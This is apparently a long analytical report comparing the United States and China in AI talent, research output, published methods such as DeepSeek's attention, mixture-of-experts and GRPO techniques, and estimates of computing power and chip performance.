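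The 87% who stayed over these six years is close to the historical rate. About 90% of Chinese students who took a PhD in the United States have stayed for the long term. Sheehan and Zhuang had reason to expect fewer to stay this time. From 2018, Chinese students faced visa restrictions and long delays, and the US government prosecuted several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The pandemic also cut travel, and in late 2025 the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30% of what it had been before.

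With a sample of only 100 people, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 92%. A single departure can also matter a great deal. Of the ten who moved to China, two founded start-ups, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua, took a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot now makes the leading Chinese open-weight models, so losing him probably affected the gap between the two countries more than keeping most of the 87 who stayed.

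### Why the American share is falling

The retention figure covers people who had already reached the United States by 2019, so it doesn't measure how many younger researchers never came, where the change is much larger. In 2019, 37% of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors studied or worked at Chinese institutions. By 2025, 69% worked in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

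Ma and Yang give two likely reasons. China's AI industry has more good jobs, and tighter American visa rules have made it harder for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering to enter the United States. Ma called the industry that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built "formidable", according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Neither Ma and Yang's study nor the older ones can separate the two causes. If jobs matter more, looser visa rules would bring back only some of the lost students.

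Chinese-educated researchers also made up a larger share of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States in 2025 than in 2022, by 4 percentage points. KrASIA cites a 2022 share of 38%, which would put the 2025 share at about 42%.

A much larger fraction of Chinese-educated authors worked in China in 2025 than in 2022, but the group grew so quickly that those working elsewhere still made up nearly as large a share of all authors. In 2022, the group made up 46% of all authors, and 43% of its members worked outside China, or about 20% of all authors. In 2025, it made up 57%, and 31% of its members worked outside China, or about 18% of all authors. The share of authors with American first degrees fell by about 5 points over the same period.

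The United States depends much more than China on researchers who took their first degrees abroad. It keeps 89% of the authors it educates as undergraduates, but they make up only about a third of the authors who work there. Without people educated elsewhere, its share of authors would fall from 34% to about 12%. In China, about 96% of authors took their first degree in the country. China would lose few authors if everyone educated elsewhere left, but it has to produce nearly all its talent itself.

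In Ma and Yang's sample, the United States employs 2,145 more authors than it educated, and China employs 1,729 fewer than it educated. For every American-educated author working in China, 30 Chinese-educated authors work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

The 30-to-one ratio in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) compares where researchers with Chinese and American first degrees work now, although the article presents it as a comparison of people moving in each direction. A Chinese researcher who took a PhD at Stanford and returned to Beijing in 2024 adds to China's retention rate and does not appear on the American side of the ratio. The ratio is clear evidence that China attracts few American-educated researchers, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers are going home.

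### Visas, returnees and travel in 2026

In the past two years China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Stan reports that the administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on each new H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers. A frontier lab could easily pay that for a researcher it badly wanted, but a university or small start-up would find it much harder. Most foreign researchers enter the American system through universities.

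The NeurIPS data probably don't yet show the full effect of these policies. Experts cited by IANS note that many people in the 2025 sample chose years ago where to study or work. Someone who started an American PhD in 2020 would appear as a US-based author in 2025, regardless of the rules for new applicants. If fewer Chinese students start doctorates in the United States now, most of the effect on the number of US-based authors will appear around 2030.

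Reports of researchers returning to China have become common. *The returnees* (Liu, June 2026) described a growing number of AI researchers going back. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) named ten people who had moved in the first half of the year, including a Nobel laureate and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. Such lists include several fields besides AI and usually leave out people who moved the other way or decided to stay. They show that China can attract some eminent scientists, but not whether more are arriving than leaving. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up is better evidence because they chose the 100 people before anyone knew where they would end up. But it ended in 2025, and a repeat now might find more departures.

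Some researchers may also stay where they are because moving has become risky. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) lists visas, security reviews and scrutiny of travel among the limits on movement. Retention rates for both countries are therefore an imperfect measure of where people want to live. If Chinese authorities discourage an AI researcher from travelling, that researcher counts as retained, even if they would rather work in California. An American-based researcher who avoids visiting China for fear of losing a visa also counts as retained.

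Most of the Americans who wrote these studies want the United States to make entry easier. Ma has called for the government to revoke the 2020 proclamation that bars some Chinese graduate students, 凤凰网 reports. Sheehan and Zhuang also recommend research grants, more certainty about visas and better teaching in American schools. A common counterargument is that foreign students may take what they learn to a rival country. The follow-up of the 100 researchers suggests that a minority do, since almost nine stayed in the United States for every one who went to China.

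### The people who built DeepSeek's models

The best evidence on a Chinese lab's staff comes from DeepSeek, which lists many contributors on its technical papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers all 223 people credited on the five main papers DeepSeek released from January 2024 to early 2025. Zegart and Johnston searched for each person in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and collected their past employers and universities, publications and citations. They found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201.

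Of those 201 researchers, 111 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for only one year and nine for five years or more.

In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on DeepSeek V3.2 and V4. The pool grew to 356 authors, 271 of whom had known affiliations.

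| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Careers wholly in China | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Authors with any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

Zegart and Johnston's "Key Team" is the core group of 31 people who appear on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven must also have been on the first five, so if Zegart and Johnston counted the same way both times, nobody dropped out of the group in more than a year. This suggests that the core stayed stable while rivals were competing for DeepSeek's staff. Some of the 31 may still have left, because a paper can credit people who left before it came out.

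In the 2026 update of the Hoover data, only ten of DeepSeek's 31 core members had careers wholly in China, and the core team's median citation count was about 1,200. These figures contradict the idea, encouraged by DeepSeek's success, that it relied on brilliant but inexperienced graduates trained entirely in China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, for instance, describes a team "entirely educated in China". The 2025 paper gives the team's median as 501 citations, while the update puts that earlier figure at about 700, so the exact increase is uncertain. The increase partly reflects the attention that DeepSeek's own papers received, but the core team already had a respectable record before that.

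Errors in the underlying profiles are a bigger concern. OpenAlex assembles them largely by computer, and many Chinese researchers' names are identical in the Latin alphabet. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston connect to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a fuel cell manufacturer. One core member supposedly spent eight years at UCLA and Optica, a society for optical science. Some of these entries probably belong to other people with the same name.

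False matches like these would make DeepSeek's authors look more international than they are. Leaving out the 85 authors without known affiliations has the same effect, because the people missing from the 2025 study had published very little and were probably junior staff. The true share with careers wholly in China is therefore probably higher than 53.5%. The Brookings description may still exaggerate, but it could be closer to the truth than it appears from the data. False matches may also inflate the citation counts, especially for authors with American affiliations, who average 4,108 citations.

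### Did America train DeepSeek's researchers and then lose them?

The Hoover Institution found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile contributors ended up in China. Only 13 people had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them also went back. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has a retention problem, because its institutions "train researchers who leave".

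That result doesn't contradict the finding that 87 of 100 Chinese researchers stayed, because the two studies selected people in opposite ways. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States and checked how many left. Zegart and Johnston started with the researchers who wrote a Chinese company's papers, and most of them naturally live in China.

Data on DeepSeek's staff can't measure how well the United States retains Chinese talent, because they leave out the researchers who stayed there. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, 100 return, and a Chinese lab hires 20 of them. All 20 of the lab's American-trained staff would be returnees, but that would also be true if 900 had returned. The data do show that a small number of returnees can be very useful to a leading lab.

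Johnston and Zegart also conclude that China can produce frontier researchers without American training, and this conclusion has much better support. More than half of DeepSeek's authors with known careers never had a foreign affiliation, and errors in the data probably make that share too low. Even if the United States had kept every foreign student, DeepSeek could still have recruited most of its team.

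### How DeepSeek compares with OpenAI

Zegart and Johnston also collected citation data on the 265 people credited as authors on the system card for OpenAI's o1. These data provide the nearest thing to a direct comparison between a Chinese and an American lab. A person's h-index, shown in the table, is the largest number h for which they have h publications with at least h citations each.

| Group | People | Mean citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
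|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all authors | 211 | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, core team | 31 | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| OpenAI, o1 authors | 265 | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

Zegart and Johnston conclude that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were more established academically than their OpenAI counterparts, but they compare DeepSeek's 31 most committed people with everyone on OpenAI's list. A fair comparison would also use a core team from OpenAI. Across the full lists, OpenAI's median citation count is about a third higher and its mean is four times as high, while DeepSeek is slightly ahead on the h-index.

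OpenAI's mean citation count is higher than its median because a few people there have enormous counts. That could mean OpenAI had more exceptional researchers, the group that matters for talent density, or that it employed a few older scientists with famous papers. Citations accumulate over a career, and an excellent engineer who never writes papers may have none, so they are a weak guide to who can currently make a large training run work.

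The lists also mix different kinds of work. DeepSeek V3 credited 197 people, of whom 148 did research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. Leaving out the data labellers and business staff would probably raise DeepSeek's median. For R1, the company named 18 of the 194 people, or about 9%, as core contributors. That share doesn't measure DeepSeek's talent density, because the label describes a person's part in one project and another lab might apply it more generously.

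The teams behind DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's o1 are at least roughly comparable in size. About 150 researchers and engineers worked on V3, and the o1 system card lists 265 people, though OpenAI may have used a different rule for whom to include. Neither figure is a company's total staff, and neither is the count of 356 DeepSeek authors, which includes everyone who contributed to any of seven papers over more than two years. Still, these lists are consistent with the view that a few hundred people can build a frontier model.

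### Recruiting and pay

American labs recruit researchers educated in China as well as in the United States. Eight of the first 12 recruits to Meta Superintelligence Labs had graduated from universities in mainland China, according to a 2025 column carried by Magzter. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) cites a leaked list showing that half of the lab's initial members came from China. Meta reportedly offered $100 million sign-on bonuses to senior researchers at competitors. OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that Meta's recruiting felt "as if someone has broken into our home".

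$100 million is nearly half of what Zhipu spent on research compute in about a year. Few Chinese start-ups could match such an offer in cash, but Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them. Shares in a start-up whose value is rising as fast as Moonshot's may be worth a great deal. Researchers in China also avoid visa problems and can work in Chinese, and Sheehan and Zhuang point out that they no longer have to emigrate to work at the frontier.

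Only a few people received the very high offers, so they are a poor guide to ordinary pay. The offers show that American companies believe the best researchers are worth many times as much as good ones, but not that these companies chose the right people or have a higher concentration of top researchers than DeepSeek or Moonshot. Meta, for example, made its offers because it had fallen behind.

DeepSeek's stable core and Moonshot's flat teams are both consistent with trying to keep talent density high. The Hoover data cover DeepSeek's researchers, but no similar data exist for Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the leading Chinese open-weight model. The most detailed evidence on Chinese researchers is therefore about a lab that may no longer be China's strongest.

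### From conference authors to frontier labs

No study measures talent density the same way in both countries. The NeurIPS counts come closest, but they measure each country's pool of authors, and several features of the method make it uncertain how well the counts reflect talent density at the labs.

Publishing habits differ too much for NeurIPS papers to give a reliable comparison of the two countries' researchers. Google ranked first among institutions in this data in 2022. In 2025 Peking University ranked first, followed by Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. Part of that change may come from companies keeping more of their research private. A researcher at a closed American lab who stops submitting papers drops out of the American count while still working there. Chinese labs often describe their methods in detail, so fewer of their researchers probably drop out. This bias would make China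 look stronger relative to the United States than it is, by an unknown amount.

Some evidence suggests that frontier AI teams differ from conference authors in where they studied. The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, 凤凰网 reports, compared with around 40% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions. The OpenAI figure may be low because the credits include many people who aren't researchers, or because some contributors' degrees are hard to find. But the share at Meta's new lab is about half, so no national average could describe both teams.

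First degrees are also a rough proxy for origin, because some students earn them abroad. A student who moves from Shanghai to Boston at 18 counts as American. Workplaces can be ambiguous when a company operates in several countries. Kaiming He and colleagues developed ResNet, a method for training very deep neural networks, at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. Their paper is the most cited of this century, according to a finding by the journal Nature reported by ifeng (凤凰网). The work would be credited to China by location but to the United States by company headquarters. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua and in Hong Kong, and is now a professor at MIT who also works for Google DeepMind.

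A better study of density would need staff lists from several labs in each country, using the same definition of technical staff. It would also need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on publishing, such as ratings by colleagues who have worked in both countries or a record of whose ideas were used in successful models. Labs have good reasons to keep that information from rivals and recruiters.

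China educates far more top researchers than any other country and keeps over two-thirds of them, so a shortage of able people is unlikely to be holding back its leading labs. The evidence about the labs themselves is much weaker, but American labs probably still have an advantage in assembling the best teams, because they can hire from China, India, Europe and the United States and pay more than almost anyone else. That advantage depends on foreigners continuing to come, and it is too early to tell from the 2025 data whether they will.

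## Which country produces more of the research that matters?

China produces far more AI papers and patents than the United States, and by most counts it also has more papers at NeurIPS. American institutions still produce more of the most-cited papers and more notable models, though their lead is shrinking on both. It is harder to tell which country invents more of the methods behind frontier models, because American labs now keep most of their methods secret.

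### Papers and citations

Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in English in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Authors in China contributed to 17.8% of them and authors in the United States to 7.3%. China also had a larger share of the citations, at 20.6% compared with 12.6% for the United States. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each.

American papers attract more citations on average. The American share of citations is 1.7 times its share of papers, while for China the ratio is 1.2. These ratios are rough because the database listed no country for 39% of the 2024 papers. It also leaves out papers in Chinese, so China's true volume is higher than the database shows.

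The most-cited papers are a better guide to influence. Stanford HAI identified the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year and again credited each paper to every country with an author on it.

| Papers in the yearly top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The American lead over China fell from 31 papers to five in three years, and the size of the remaining gap depends on whether China's total includes Hong Kong. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in the 2024 list. Some of those probably had mainland authors as well, so a combined total would be between 41 and 56, which could exceed the American total of 46. The 2024 papers are still collecting citations, so the ranking may change.

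### Why patents say little about frontier models

China's lead in patents is much larger. Patent offices worldwide granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024. China accounted for 74.2% of them and the United States for 12.1%, down from a US peak of 42.8% in 2015.

The size of China's lead in patents depends on what counts as an AI patent. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify them. About 97% of the patents it labels as AI are correctly labelled, compared with about 40% for the US patent office's method. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, puts the resulting totals for 2023 at 183,302 Chinese patents and 48,197 American ones, a ratio of 3.8 to one. The ratio in the AI Index a year later was about six to one.

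Few Chinese inventors seek patents in other countries. A patent applies only where an office grants it, and filing abroad is expensive, so companies tend to do it for inventions they expect to be valuable. According to *Patents highlights* from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, Chinese applicants made 6.9% of their applications abroad in 2024, compared with 46% for American applicants. Americans also filed nearly twice as many foreign applications in total (231,536 against 123,714). These figures cover all technologies. For generative AI alone, WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts more than 43,000 Chinese inventions in 2024 and 2025 and notes the same tendency to file at home. Filing mainly at home doesn't prove that the inventions are poor, since China is itself a huge market.

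American AI patents have more influence than Chinese ones by the usual measure, citations from later patents. American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 30%. Some of that gap reflects age, because the United States held a larger share of the early patents. But Stanford HAI found that ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese patents still had no citations, compared with 19% of American ones.

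Sources disagree about which country's AI patents depend more on the other's. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American patents much less often. Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI patents rely heavily on American technology and that American patents rely less on Chinese work. One possible explanation is that American applicants must disclose the earlier work they know of, so their patents cite more of it. If so, a raw count of citations would overstate how much Americans depend on Chinese work.

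US law also holds down the country's AI patent total. *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), an article by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that US examiners often reject AI inventions as abstract ideas run on ordinary computers, while China, Japan and South Korea are more permissive.

The bigger problem with counting patents is that the companies with the most mostly don't build frontier models. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, holds the most generative AI patents, with nearly 3,000. In China the leaders are Tencent, the insurer Ping An and the search company Baidu, and the national electricity grid operator has more than 1,100. None of these four is among the five most important Chinese frontier developers.

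### How one conference can have two leaders

NeurIPS is much more selective. KrASIA reports that it accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, a count that apparently leaves out some of its smaller tracks. The Economist assigned each paper to the country where its lead author worked, and counted 2,152 for China and 1,810 for the United States. It was the first time China had led. The totals for all countries add up to about 5,760, close to the size of the whole conference, so each paper counts once.

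Another count of accepted papers put the United States slightly ahead, at about 2,450 to China's 2,370. Its rule for assigning papers to countries isn't clear, but it probably credits a paper to every country with an author on it. If it counted each paper only once, at most about 1,000 would be left for the rest of the world, whereas The Economist found about 1,800 with lead authors outside the two countries.

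Two imaginary papers show how much the rule matters. The first has a lead author and three co-authors in Beijing, and one co-author in California. The second has a lead author in Zurich and one co-author in California.

| Counting rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the lead author | 1 | 0 |
| Every country with an author | 1 | 2 |
| Every author | 4 | 2 |

The second rule favors the United States if its researchers often contribute to papers led from other countries, and the third favors China if its teams are large. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States. These figures are too high to be paper counts and are probably counts of author entries. China leads by 33% on that count and by 19% on The Economist's.

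Even the ranking of institutions varies by source. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) counted each distinct affiliation on a paper, so a professor who also works at Google adds one entry for the university and one for Google. They ranked Tsinghua first and Google second, while Paper Copilot places Peking University between them.

The lead-author rule is probably the best guide to where the work happens, because the first-named author of a machine learning paper has usually done most of it. By that rule China is ahead, though by far less than in papers overall. Acceptance is also fairly weak evidence that a paper is important. According to Praas and colleagues, researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers, but three papers are too few to settle the question.

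Some of the more dramatic conference figures look unreliable. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that China published 812 papers on responsible AI at selected conferences in 2025 and the United States 394. A year earlier, the United States had led by 788 to 322. A change in the method or in the choice of conferences seems more likely than a halving of American output in one year.

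### Notable models

The AI Index also counts notable models, using a list that Epoch AI keeps by hand. Epoch AI includes a model if it meets any of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations (another Epoch AI page still gives the threshold as 1,000);
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
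- the best performance at the time on a recognised benchmark;
- historical importance, or similar importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Stanford HAI then counts a model for every country where at least one of its authors works. The table gives the numbers as each year's AI Index first published them.

| Year of release | United States | China | American models per Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
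| 2022 | 16 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |

China's count almost certainly did not double in 2025, although The Next Web wrote that it had. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, and in the updated version the number of releases fell in 2025 in every major region. China's revised figure for 2024 must therefore be above 30. The 2025 edition counted 58 models from the United States, China and Europe for 2024, and the list now has 98 for that year from all countries. The figures for 2025 may rise in the same way, so China's apparent rapid gain in the table is much less certain than the American lead.

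The criteria for notable models favour the United States a little, since a model can qualify just by being expensive to train. They also favour companies that release many versions. In 2025 Alibaba had 11 notable models, DeepSeek four and Moonshot three, but few people would call Alibaba's research more important than the other two companies' combined.

### Three Chinese methods that others use

None of these counts shows who had the ideas. DeepSeek has published three methods that are now common in open-weight models.

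DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, reduces the memory a model needs to read long texts. A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses all the earlier tokens to produce the next one. For each earlier token it stores a key, which is used to determine whether the token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. With long documents, these keys and values can fill a chip's memory. Google researchers had already reduced the memory needed by making several parts of the model share keys and values. DeepSeek's method stores one short summary of each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it.

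Each layer of DeepSeek V3 has 128 attention heads, which process the earlier text in parallel. Each head uses keys and values of 128 numbers, so a standard design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576, about 57 times fewer. Moonshot used the same method in Kimi K2, and the French company Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3.

The second method changes how a model divides its work. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then store a lot of knowledge without using all its parameters on every token. Google researchers had used this design in large language models since 2017, sometimes with thousands of experts, but the experts were full-sized. In January 2024, DeepSeek proposed splitting each expert into several smaller ones, using more of them at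 a time, and keeping a few shared experts that process every token.

Splitting experts into smaller ones allows many more combinations for the same amount of calculation. Choosing two of 16 experts at a time gives 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and choosing eight of the resulting 64 gives about 4.4 billion, so the router can match experts to tokens much more precisely.

Kimi K2 has 384 experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus a shared one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b have 128 experts each, and Llama 4 Maverick also has a shared expert. The American companies may not have copied DeepSeek, though. Databricks, also American, released a model with smaller experts only two months after DeepSeek's paper, so it must have been working on the idea already.

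DeepSeek's third method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), simplifies reinforcement learning. A lab needs to know whether an answer was better than the model usually manages on that question. The standard algorithm, which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is often about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score relative to the group:

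advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct reasoning more likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

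DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 and used it to train R1. In the United States, Nvidia has used it for its Nemotron models, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, based Olmo 3's training on it. ByteDance and Alibaba have published improved versions.

### American firsts

These methods make an existing kind of model cheaper or easier to train (a later section covers the compute savings). Most of the research behind that kind of model is American. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed training on human preferences, and in 2022 Google researchers showed that models solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps.

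OpenAI was also first with large-scale reasoning models. It used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and found that accuracy rose with both more training and more time spent reasoning. WIPO credits o1 with making this approach prominent in late 2024. DeepSeek followed four months later with R1. OpenAI had published o1's results but not its training method, so DeepSeek had to develop its own, which it described in detail. Many other labs learned how to build a reasoning model from DeepSeek's paper.

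The most important ideas since 2017 have come mainly from American companies, while China has become a major source of improvements that others adopt. But the transformer relies on the shortcuts between layers in ResNet, which came from Microsoft's Beijing lab. Chinese companies also adopt smaller improvements from the United States. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a modified version of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights that the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024.

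### What American labs don't publish

All comparisons of published work probably understate American research. Companies produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, but they contributed six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Stanford HAI names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their largest models.

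Chinese researchers have more reason to publish. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that companies which release open models may also encourage their staff to publish. By contrast, if OpenAI developed a method in 2023 and never described it, the method would appear in none of the counts above, and DeepSeek would get the credit if it published the same idea a year later.

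This bias also affects the evidence on adoption. Moonshot publishes its designs, so outsiders know that it uses DeepSeek's attention method, but they can't tell whether Claude or Gemini uses that method or a better one. The list of known adopters therefore covers mostly Chinese companies, smaller Western ones and the few open models from large American labs.

Still, secrecy limits a method's influence. A method that stays inside OpenAI can improve only OpenAI's models until someone leaks or rediscovers it, while anyone can build on GRPO. If "research that matters" means research that other people can use, China's position is stronger than its record of firsts suggests. If it means the knowledge needed to build the best model, the United States is probably ahead, because its labs can combine everything DeepSeek publishes with their own unpublished methods. American models' lead on the broad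 indices could reflect better unpublished methods, but American labs also have much more compute, and the published record doesn't show how much each contributes.

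## How much computing power does each country have?

In a December report on the Tech Statecraft website, Pilz and Khan projected that the five largest AI developers in the United States will have about ten times as much compute as the five largest in China at the end of 2026. Most other recent estimates of the US lead over China range from seven to one to 11 to one, but an official Chinese institute has put China ahead. No government or company publishes a full count of its AI chips, so all these figures are inferences.

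### Estimating a number that nobody publishes

Most estimates start with chip sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates sales for the main designers. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides each company's reported revenue among its products, then divides each product's share by its price. AMD, for example, said that its AI processors brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. If all of them had been MI300X chips at $12,500 each, AMD would have sold more than 400,000. The real calculation covers several products with uncertain prices, so Epoch AI repeats it many times with different values to get a range.

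Other designers reveal less. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so You and colleagues work from Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. For Amazon, they start with two data centre campuses that hold about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips and assume these are roughly half of the total.

Huawei's chips are even harder to count. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put the number of Ascend chips at 200,000, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000. You et al. chose 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gave much more detail and the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

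Sales figures don't show which country the chips ended up in. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI uses customs records to follow them from there, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Smuggled chips appear in these records under the wrong country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) smuggled into China through 2025, or about a third of all China's compute.

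Analysts can also count data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements, which works well for the largest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 of these in July 2026, only three of them in China. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

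But those 60 sites hold only about 27% of the world's AI compute, and the rest is much harder to observe. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify. Comparing only large data centres would overstate the American lead if Chinese companies spread their chips over smaller sites or hide them better.

Company disclosures fill some of the gaps, but ByteDance, probably China's largest buyer, is private and files no accounts with a stock exchange. Information about the chips it rents usually comes from other sources. For example, the British data centre company Nscale got nearly 75% of its 2025 sales from one customer, which its stock-market filing did not name. The Financial Times identified the customer as ByteDance, which was renting 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance was Nscale's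 biggest customer before its IPO*).

That is a small order, and nobody outside the industry knows how many similar orders exist. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022. If Chinese customers rented just 5% of that, they would have access to another 800,000 H100 equivalents, which is more than the median estimate of how many have been smuggled.

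### Putting different chips on one scale

Adding up chips requires a common unit, because the fastest do many times as much work as the slowest. Pilz and Khan use the B300 equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia B300 at calculations on 8-bit numbers. They convert other chips by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the B300's, which is about 5,000 trillion calculations a second.

The table does this for three chips that Chinese companies use. It also compares their memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. The figures for Nvidia's chips come from its published specifications.

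| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion calculations a second) | B300 equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Bandwidth relative to a B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 0.40 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,550 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.06 | 4.0 | 0.50 |

One B300 therefore matches about two and a half H100s, three Ascend 910Cs or 17 H20s. Some versions of the B300 are slower, at about 4,500 trillion calculations a second, and using that figure would raise the other chips' values relative to the B300 by a ninth.

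The Ascend figure is the least certain. Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is twice the 16-bit speed, as it is for the older 910B. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) supports the result. It equates 300,000 Ascend 910Cs with 100,000 Nvidia B200s, which have about the same 8-bit speed as B300s.

Huawei's entire AI chip output for 2025 comes to about 210,000 B300 equivalents. The top five American developers will each have, on average, more than six times that at the end of 2026.

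The unit describes a chip's maximum speed, and real systems run well below it. It also ignores software and the connections between chips, which both tend to favour Nvidia. Another limitation is that newer Nvidia chips can do many calculations with 4-bit numbers, which older ones and the 910C can't. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if China got no American chips at all, the United States would gain 21 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026 when measured by 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much when measured by 4-bit speed.

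### Why the H20 moves from last to first

The H20 is by far the slowest chip in the table, but it has more memory bandwidth than both the H100 and the Ascend 910C. Nvidia designed it for China when US rules limited how fast exported chips could calculate but not how fast they could read memory.

Which property matters depends on the work. A model with 40 billion parameters, each taking up one byte, fills 40 gigabytes of memory. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read all 40 gigabytes and do about 80 billion calculations. The H20 can read 40 gigabytes 100 times a second, so it can produce at most 100 tokens a second, compared with 84 for the H100. The H20 can do the calculations for 3,700 tokens a second, so its slow processor hardly matters here.

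Now suppose the same model has to read a document of 10,000 tokens before it answers. It can process the tokens together, so it loads the parameters only once for all 10,000. The work requires about 800 trillion calculations, which take at least 2.7 seconds on the H20 and 0.4 seconds on the H100. Pretraining resembles this task, so the H20 is poorly suited to it.

Operators usually serve many users at once, so a chip produces several tokens each time it reads the model's parameters, and calculation speed matters more. But an H20 is still far more than 6% as useful as a B300 for answering questions. It is also useful in reinforcement learning, because the model is writing answers for much of that stage.

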